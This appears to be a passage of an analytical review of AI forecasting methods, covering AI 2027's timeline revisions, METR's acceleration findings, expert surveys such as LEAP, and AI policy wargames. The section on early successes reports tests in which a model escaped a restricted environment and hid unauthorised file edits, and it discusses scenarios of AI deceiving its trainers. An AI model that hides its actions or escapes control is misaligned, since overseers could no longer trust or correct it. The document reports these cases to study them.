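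The forecasting company FutureSearch was only partly independent, because its forecasters had contributed to the timelines research for AI 2027. Their median forecast for superhuman programmers was 2032, the most cautious of any contributor's. After a year, the company's reviewer found an unnerving number of parallels between the scenario and real events, but moved the forecast only one year earlier, to 2031.

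Some of the scenario's parallels with real events are loose. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the US defence secretary labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over what the company would allow, a label that a judge later blocked. Both involve politics and safety, but a government punishing a company is very different from a company removing its own staff. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many details of a story were right, and notes that little had emerged from China, which plays a major part in the scenario.

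### The model behind the dates

The team has changed its timelines model more than once since 2025. The original relied heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Two objections are that nobody knows how long those tasks must be before AI can replace programmers entirely, and that people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now accept that both are huge weaknesses.

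In December 2025 the team replaced its original model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028. FutureSearch explains that it moved because METR's measure of task length was by then doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and because new coding agents had impressed Kokotajlo.

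In August 2026, the team added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u is the uplift, the simple version assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is therefore

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

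which leads to May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in April, which is probably too high. Starting from 1.2 would give a date of May 2029, and starting from 4 would give September 2027.

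Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and task length gave him much the same date. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would give, because he chose the parameters for all three methods. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters but may have been biased towards its existing views. Lifland uses later dates than the model gives, to allow for unnoticed mistakes. He did the same with the original model and now thinks his date of 2030 looks better than the model's December 2028.

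### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the team's forecasts changed again. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks, and METR's tentative attribution of 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

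In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits a twofold speed-up, with AI contributing 80% of it on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The 1.7 figure would put the world five months ahead of AI 2027 on the measure that stood at only 17% in February.

In the update, every author now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

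The team's model also failed to predict the METR result. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the August version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Either something very unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. If the overall speed-up were 1.4 instead of 2, AI's share of it would be 1.4^0.8 ≈ 1.3, and the case for such a large change would be much weaker.

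Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes several objections:

- METR studied the automation of AI research. It did not study whether automated researchers could quickly produce AI that surpasses experts in everything else, which may require data from the outside world.
- METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation but did not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments. By one model, doubling that relative to its trend would speed up progress by 1.24 times.
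- Staff at Anthropic reported that AI made their work as much as 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Answers from researchers at OpenAI imply a speed-up of only about 1.3.

The first objection is the strongest, because the forecast about expert-level AI depends on a step that METR's evidence doesn't cover. The second is less damaging, because if Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power because AI had made them more productive, AI was still partly responsible for the faster progress. But a company can't keep multiplying its supply of chips at will, so this source of acceleration may not last. The third is a good reason to distrust the staff's own estimates, but METR treated them as very loose evidence.

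Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the default. This seems reasonable, given that the evidence comes mainly from one company and is mostly secret. It is also a reason to be cautious about planning around the team's median forecast, which moved later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026.

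### What early success says about the later story

Most of the predictions that have come true extend trends in computing power, revenue and coding ability. The claims that matter most are about misaligned AI, stolen models and an arms race, and very different theories are consistent with the same trends. Kokotajlo considered AI 2027 more speculative than his 2021 scenario, which extended fairly ordinary trends throughout. AI 2027 does so for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion.

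Bayes' rule shows how much the early success should count. For two theories A and B and evidence E,

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E given A) / P(E given B).

Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in three theories: AI soon reaches a plateau, AI advances quickly and stays under control, or AI advances quickly and escapes control. If the progress of 2025 and 2026 had a 10% chance under the first theory and a 60% chance under each of the other two, the theories' probabilities change from 33% each to about 8%, 46% and 46%. Loss of control becomes more likely only because a plateau becomes less likely, and the evidence doesn't help decide whether fast-advancing AI would stay under control.

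To decide between them, researchers need evidence about how AI systems behave. Some of the existing evidence resembles the scenario. In tests that FutureSearch describes, Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted environment after researchers told it to try. In another test, it edited files it was not supposed to change and then hid the edits. The concealment is stronger evidence than a revenue figure, because a well-controlled model should not hide what it has done. But the AI in the later part of AI 2027 pursues its own goals over months and deceives the people training it. Hiding edits in one test doesn't show that a model has such lasting goals, and FutureSearch acknowledges that Mythos had not reached even the level of Agent-2, which might be able to survive and copy itself after escaping.

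The claim that a model is aligned will also be hard to grade, since a model might behave well because it has good goals or because it is being tested.

The geopolitical predictions have been less accurate. In the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI companies and prioritizes acquiring computing power. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead found no sign of this by August and call the chapter more of a miss. They also doubt that the leading American companies are as secure as the scenario's OpenBrain, which by then can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. But the scenario puts Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, which is close to the four months the team cites.

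The close race between American companies matters more for the endings, because it makes the slowdown ending look less plausible than it did in 2025. A company could stop for half a year to make its AI safer and still be in front if it were nine months ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. The team seems to agree, since it now says it doesn't expect the leading company to be far ahead or to slow down voluntarily.

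### AI 2040 and the test for a recommended future

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies must make their AI research public, dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

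If no such agreement exists in 2029, that won't make AI 2040 a bad forecast. The team calls the adoption of its plan a recommendation and says it doesn't expect it to happen. But it does offer the effects that follow adoption as predictions. The plan can therefore fail in two ways: governments may be unable or unwilling to adopt it, or they may adopt it and find that it doesn't work. Its chance of success is

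P(adopted) × P(works, given adoption).

In a hypothetical example, a strict treaty with a 5% chance of adoption and an 80% chance of working if adopted has a 4% chance of success. A weaker agreement with a 40% chance of adoption and a 20% chance of working if adopted has an 8% chance. The team compares its plan with four alternatives, and a fair comparison needs both probabilities for each of them.

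The plan's dates already look doubtful. The team chose 2029 for the agreement because it needed a concrete timeline, but four months later its members were forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the two governments would sign the agreement about two years after AI had begun to take over its own development. The November update therefore calls for an immediate pause or substantial slowdown across the industry, ideally followed by an international agreement. An assessment of the plan now has to consider whether governments could secure such a pause within months, and whether it would last until they had negotiated a treaty.

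The plan also assumes that every company publishes its research, which would let governments see how close anyone is to a dangerous system. But a country secretly breaking the agreement could read the same research and would need less computing power to catch up. The plan works only if inspectors can find hidden data centres before that country catches up. The team has published supplements on covert projects and verification, so critics can challenge specific assumptions about what inspectors could detect.

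The team argues that most AI policy proposals would fail "scenario scrutiny", its term for trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. The attempt can reveal missing steps or unwelcome side effects. But a good writer can make a bad plan sound convincing, and detail makes a story more persuasive without making it more probable. A stronger test would have opponents write the most plausible story in which the plan fails, then ask the plan's proponents which step they would change.

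The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project also describes futures that people might choose. In its "Tool AI" scenario, developers build powerful systems with limited independence and get many of the benefits of AGI without its risks. In the "d/acc" scenario, people develop decentralised technology that emphasises defence, including local energy and food supplies. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios, using expert interviews and several rounds of feedback, and intended each to be plausible under specific conditions.

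Nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. That is evidence that a Tool AI future is attractive, but not that companies would give up building agents, which had become a major product by 2026. Support for a ban may also be limited. One reader reported that only one of 39 respondents to an Effective Altruism Forum survey had voted to ban AI agents, although the question implied a permanent ban.

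The same reader objected to the d/acc scenario on practical grounds, saying that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of electricity and that growing food in containers under artificial light is very inefficient. People can check these objections against current prices, and can replace the batteries with cheaper storage without abandoning the rest of the scenario.

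## Asking experts for probabilities and playing scenarios out

The AI 2027 team set its own probabilities and ran about 25 tabletop exercises to see how people might act in its story. Other researchers have used these methods on a larger scale, either asking hundreds of people how likely each of several described futures is, or giving people the roles of governments and AI companies and watching what they do.

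### Five levels of automation

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. When respondents were asked about AI outperforming people at all jobs, a question meant to be logically equivalent, the median was 120 years.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked when AI would be able to do a given share of "human tasks", meaning everything people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. They avoided terms such as AGI. Some questions allowed many specialised systems to share the work (narrow AI), while others required a single algorithm to do all of it (broad AI). They approached randomly selected people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and collected 406 email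 addresses, and 164 people completed the survey.

The table shows how many years from 2018 the respondents thought each level would take.

| Share of human tasks | Median for a 10% chance | Median for a 50% chance | Median for a 90% chance | Mean for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 22 |
| 90%, narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 | 65 |
| 90%, broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 61 |
| 99%, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 | 78 |
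| 99%, broad | 30 | 50 | 100 | 106 |

The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to do half of all paid tasks by 2028, and an even chance of being able to do 99% of them by 2068. All five scenarios can come true one after another, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. The 2028 forecast will be hard to score because people would first have to agree on how to count tasks.

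The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When asked directly when AI would be able to do 50% of tasks, the median respondent said in ten years. In a separate question, the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 40% of tasks after five years and 60% after ten, which would put 50% at seven and a half years if progress between those points were linear.

The means put the broad version four years before the narrow one, which is impossible because a single system that can do 90% of tasks also meets the standard for AI systems taken together. The medians don't have this problem. The inconsistency in the means may arise partly because Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out answers above 5,000 years, which they interpreted as "never". Leaving out such answers lowers the mean, and they removed eight for the broad version and six for the narrow one.

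People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than people at the two general conferences. This is unsurprising, since researchers who think human-level AI is far off have less reason to attend a conference about it.

### If there is a catastrophe, which one?

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance how an existential catastrophe would happen if AI caused one. They invited 135 people, received 75 replies and published the results in 2021. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent AI, a gradual loss of control, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that researchers should examine the scenarios more closely and look for others.

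Their question didn't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance and someone who gives it 50% could both say that a quarter of that risk comes from war, but the first would be giving a catastrophic AI war a 0.25% chance and the second 12.5%. Kyle Kilian, whose survey was then in preparation, saw the two projects as closely related but had people rate separate conditions instead of whole scenarios.

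### LEAP's three futures

The largest continuing effort of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since mid-2025, it has surveyed computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers about once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

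LEAP describes three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research done in months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better |
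| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing |

An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more, but it counts even if nobody uses it.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same descriptions in a separate survey. They asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matches the world, and to give the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. LEAP ran a shorter version of this survey in February 2026. The table gives each group's median probability, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

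| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 231 | 24% (12–31) | 50% (40–60) | 20% (10–30) |
| LEAP superforecasters | 55 | 26% (15–34) | 54% (48–62) | 15% (10–28) |
| LEAP public | 706 | 28% (20–35) | 49% (40–55) | 20% (15–29) |
| Experts in the separate survey | 121 | 30% (18–60) | 50% (30–60) | 10% (5–20) |

The medians in a row don't have to add up to 100%, because the middle answer for each scenario can come from a different person.

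LEAP's experts considered rapid progress twice as likely as experts in the separate survey did. Karger and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Economists made up 57% of the experts in their survey but only 23% of LEAP's, and their survey began in October 2025, four months before LEAP's. The mix of professions can't explain the whole gap, because LEAP's economists gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure for economists in the separate survey.

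The separate survey may also have attracted unusual people. Its organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished. It took eight hours on average, so respondents had to be willing to spend a working day on the subject. The organisers weighted the economists' answers because too few were senior or North American, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

### Futures that fit no description

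Each of LEAP's descriptions combines abilities that may advance at different speeds. In mathematics, AI has already gone beyond the slow scenario by solving many well-known open problems. If AI does years of research in days by 2030 but robots still struggle with dishwashers, none of the three descriptions will be accurate.

Experts asked which scenario will fit best can always choose one, because some description will be the closest even if none comes true in full. So if the rapid scenario has a 20% chance of fitting best, there is a far lower chance that everything in it happens, including the prize-quality novels and the plumbing robots.

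People can also disagree about what "best" means even when they agree about the facts. Karger and colleagues divide AI ability into research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Suppose that in 2030 research and problem-solving match the rapid scenario, agency matches the moderate one, and creativity and robotics match the slow one. A judge who counts exact matches would find two for slow, two for rapid and only one for moderate. Another judge might score the levels 1, 2 and 3 and add up the squared differences from each scenario:

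- slow: 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 9
- moderate: 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4
- rapid: 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9

This judge would choose moderate, although it describes only one of the five areas correctly.

Asking about each ability separately avoids this problem. Karger and colleagues did some of this. For example, they asked how likely it is that experts in 2030 will agree that a household robot on sale can reliably do at least four of five chores. But separate questions make the survey longer, and it already took a day.

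LEAP also asks about AI's overall impact on society, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. A single scale makes such changes easy to track, but a government can't tell from a level 9 forecast whether to prepare for mass unemployment or cheap medicine.

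Another objection, from Bouchard (2025) in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, is that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress, and that offering it as the lowest option could push people towards higher estimates. One of LEAP's researchers replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard would have preferred a lowest option in which AI hardly improves after 2025. Events have since ruled that out, but the criticism of the survey's design still holds, because respondents may take the three options as a hint about which outcomes are reasonable.

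Such hints can change answers greatly. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which people who answered with a percentage gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. LEAP could measure the effect of its three options by giving a random half of the panel a fourth, lower option.

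### A share of the vote is not a probability

LEAP's first version of the question, from mid-2025, had a different flaw. Panelists had to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance. But a predicted share of votes is not the probability of an outcome. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote, for example, may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

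Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. The expert thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 15% would choose it even if it didn't. The expected share of the panel is then

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%,

more than double the expert's own probability.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal thinks many respondents misread the question, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. The institute corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as a predicted share of the panel. Its researchers defended asking about the panel. They can score a prediction about a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario happened.

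Under the newer wording, about which scenario will get the most votes, respondents do give a probability, but it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. In an example from titotal, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress was rapid and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The correct answer for that person is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%. Titotal recommends also asking people for their own view, which would take little effort and would show how far the two answers differ.

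### What would follow from each scenario

In later waves, LEAP asked experts what else would happen in the slow and rapid progress scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, from June and July 2026. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. For US life expectancy in 2100, the median forecasts were 85 and 95 years. In the rapid scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Experts expected life satisfaction worldwide to change little in any scenario.

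The descriptions stop at 2030, so experts forecasting for 2100 have to make their own assumptions about the other 70 years. Two experts could give different figures for life expectancy because they disagree about medicine or because they assume AI develops differently after 2030.

The scenario may also settle less than planners hope. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into two parts:

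Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

Here Y is an outcome such as economic growth, and S is whether progress is rapid. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if everyone knew S, and the second is the uncertainty that knowing S would remove. For US growth in the years before 2050, the second term was only 4.6% of the total for economists and AI experts together.

One reason is that the experts thought rapid progress unlikely. If rapid progress has probability p and changes average growth by d, the second term is p(1 − p)d². Raising p from 15% to 50% would roughly double this term, but it would still be less than a tenth of the total if the first term stayed the same. Experts disagree much more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about whether it will arrive. The British and OECD scenarios start from levels of AI ability, so they need several economic outcomes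 for each level. Two of the British scenarios, for example, have the same level of AI but opposite effects on jobs.

Readers can easily mistake a conditional forecast for an overall one. In the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. A person with these views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625), in about 2057, assuming the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

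The ninth wave covered disasters, and many of its questions again depended on the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a major catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts gave a catastrophe linked to AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute now also has a group of language models forecast such risks on a public dashboard, and it can update these forecasts much more often than those of an expert panel.

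### How Intelligence Rising works

Survey respondents can give probabilities only for futures that somebody has already described, whereas players in a role-playing game can do things its designers never thought of.

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed Intelligence Rising from a free-form exercise into a structured game in 2019. In the standard version, two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn has four steps:

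1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its AI research capacity. It can keep these choices secret.
3. A facilitator resolves all the actions at once, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.
4. The facilitator describes how the world has changed, including any harm from new AI applications.

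Teams do research to move up a "technology tree" with four levels. The top level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, whether it is safe depends partly on a dice roll, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included students, staff of AI companies and members of think tanks. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

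The facilitators noticed several recurring patterns:

- Companies raced each other, stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves.
- Teams stole AI models and research secrets in nearly every game.
- Players formed national blocs, and a bloc that was losing the race sometimes attacked the leader to stop it.
- Several teams often reached the top level on the same turn.
- Governments reacted slowly, and some that acted early on safety later lost interest.
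- Good endings almost always required cooperation between competitors, who found it hard to trust each other.

Some of these are useful warnings. A plan that ends when somebody wins the race can easily omit an attack by the losing side, and a government could work out now how it would detect or prevent one. The loss of interest after early success is less dramatic but arguably more useful, because few people would think to include it in a scenario.

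### Rules, facilitators and players

The same patterns are weak evidence of how likely such events are, because some follow from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments usually had trouble keeping up. The limit of two policy actions per turn also makes it harder for governments to respond.

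The dice have a similar effect. When several teams build transformative AI, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. If each system has a probability s of being safe, the chance that at least one of k systems is unsafe is

1 − sᵏ.

If s is 70%, the chance of a bad ending is 30% with one developer, 51% with two and 66% with three. Players would learn that having more developers is more dangerous even if nobody raced or cut corners. But real companies that use similar safety methods might succeed or fail together. If their results were always the same, the risk would stay at 30% however many there were. The designers may be right to treat the risks as independent, but playing the game can't provide evidence for that because the rules already assume it.

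The facilitators decide what happens when a player tries something the rules don't cover, such as nationalising a company, and they sometimes made different decisions from one another. They also helped design the game and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher, who led the sessions that collected their views. The paper acknowledges these biases. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and for the rest they relied mainly on memory and on reports they had written for some clients. Memorable endings, such as a war over Taiwan, may therefore carry too much weight.

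The players also differed from typical decision-makers. Most came from groups already interested in AI risk, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement. Of the 35 games with a location, 21 were in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and none in China. The facilitators' observation that China was generally more consistent than the United States in dealing with risk therefore probably reflects how people in Britain and America imagine the Chinese government more than how that government would behave. The facilitators also found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

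The national blocs are more interesting because nobody told the players to form them. The Chinese government and the Chinese company were separate teams, but their players spent most of their turns planning together at one table. Even here, the players may have been acting out what they had read about China.

The facilitators could separate these influences by changing one thing at a time. They could run half of their games with separate safety rolls and half with a shared one, or have the same facilitator run games with different kinds of players. If losing blocs still attacked the leader under every set of rules, the pattern would be more convincing.

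### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises let the players decide much less. In each one, participants face a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Led by someone playing the National Security Advisor, they discuss what the crisis means for the United States and recommend a response to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a two-turn scenario. Participants first learn from US intelligence that China's Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support.

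Participants had to judge whether either claim was credible, and they concluded that the government needed to be much better at assessing such claims quickly. They also wanted an agreed way for the government to work with AI companies. A government can start building both capacities before any crisis, whether or not China ever launches such a programme.

The runs also showed which disagreements led participants to give different advice. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even though the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those more worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. A government could therefore make a better decision by studying in advance how long a first-mover advantage would last.

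The choice of crisis limits what the exercise can show. Both turns involve a claim about AGI that is hard to verify, so participants were very likely to ask for better ways to verify one. If the crisis had been a sudden wave of layoffs, they might have asked for better employment data. RAND plans its exercises as a series, and if participants identified the same need in several different crises, the government would have a stronger reason to act on it.

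### Do players learn or predict better?

Intelligence Rising was designed mainly for teaching, so its success depends more on what players learn than on whether its endings come true. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2024 that evaluations of its effect on participants were forthcoming. As evidence, they and RAND report what people said and did during play. Neither offers a controlled comparison showing that players learned more than they would have from a briefing, or that they made better forecasts afterwards.

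Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign officials to play the game or to spend the same time reading and discussing its material. A few months later, both groups could forecast the same events and respond to a crisis new to both. The test would need to include forecasts because vivid play could make people worse at forecasting. Players who have just simulated a war over Taiwan may think such a war more likely, as Tetlock's experts judged the break-up of Canada more likely after imagining it.

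Games and surveys could also correct each other's weaknesses. If a losing bloc attacks the leader in game after game, LEAP could ask its panel how likely such an attack would be in a close race between the United States and China. This would give a probability, which games can't provide, for an event that surveys might otherwise have left out.

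## Whether scenarios can be validated before the outcome is known

Suppose LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that a country losing the AI race would attack the leader. If no attack came, their estimate could still have been right. Anyone can check a weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days, because it should rain on about 20 of them. AGI will arrive at most once, and by only one route, so there will be no similar set of outcomes to check the experts' estimate against.

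A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, even when the forecasts can be scored. If one expert gave a catastrophe a 10% chance, another gave it 30%, and it doesn't happen, the odds that the first expert had the better estimate rise by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3.

Scenarios are harder to test, because writers who say only that something could happen are not wrong if something else does. The war over Taiwan in CFG's scenario may never happen, but it could still have been a real possibility when CFG described it. Nobody can rerun the years in between to see how often war would have broken out.

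Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that readers can only judge how plausible the futures they describe are, because nobody can prove or disprove them. This is fair for a whole scenario but too pessimistic about its parts, since people have already graded the early figures in AI 2027. Several partial tests are possible before the outcome is known, and each can reveal a different kind of weakness.

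### The missing track record

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did most of the drafting, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The companies behind those models have a financial interest in how soon people expect AGI, so the review's judgements are worth checking, though this doesn't make them wrong.

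Scenarios are hard to validate mainly because no forecast of AGI's arrival has reached its predicted date. Older predictions were mostly informal and vague. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed.

They also warn that people who are accurate about next year's test scores may be poor judges of when AI will match humans in general. Evidence from politics is more encouraging. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Philip Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones. But skill varies by subject. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up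 to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers had chosen things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. AI changes fast, so these results only weakly support trusting long-range AI forecasts.

Independent checks are also rare. According to Sarma and colleagues, influential models of AI progress usually come from a single team or individual, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. This gap is the easiest to close because outsiders can do all of this before the outcome is known.

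### Forecasts that affect the outcome

A published forecast or scenario can change the events it describes, an effect known as reflexivity. Moore's law became a target for the chip industry, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts can work similarly. Predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed progress up, while predictions of slow progress may reduce investment or make people complacent.

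Warnings can make the outcomes they describe less likely, which makes them especially hard to grade. Suppose a disaster would have a 40% chance if nobody worried about it, and a published scenario persuades companies to take precautions that cut the chance to 10%. A sceptic thinks the chance was 10% all along. Both views put the chance at 10%, so whether the disaster happens cannot help decide between them.

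Researchers would have to look directly for a scenario's effect on people's decisions, for example by asking whether companies changed their plans after reading it. Writers could help by giving two probabilities, one assuming that people ignore the scenario and one accounting for their reactions. They seldom do, and a writer who hopes to prevent a disaster has an incentive to publish only the higher number.

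### Agreement between separate teams

If two teams independently applied the same method to the same question and produced very different maps, the results would depend heavily on who did the work. CFG published enough of its method for a second team to try this with the same nine parameters.

Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose each team rejects 10% of the pairs of values as incompatible. Two teams choosing at random would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

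κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the teams agree on 90% of pairs, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each team would then reject only half of the pairs the other rejected, and the rejections determine which futures the map leaves out.

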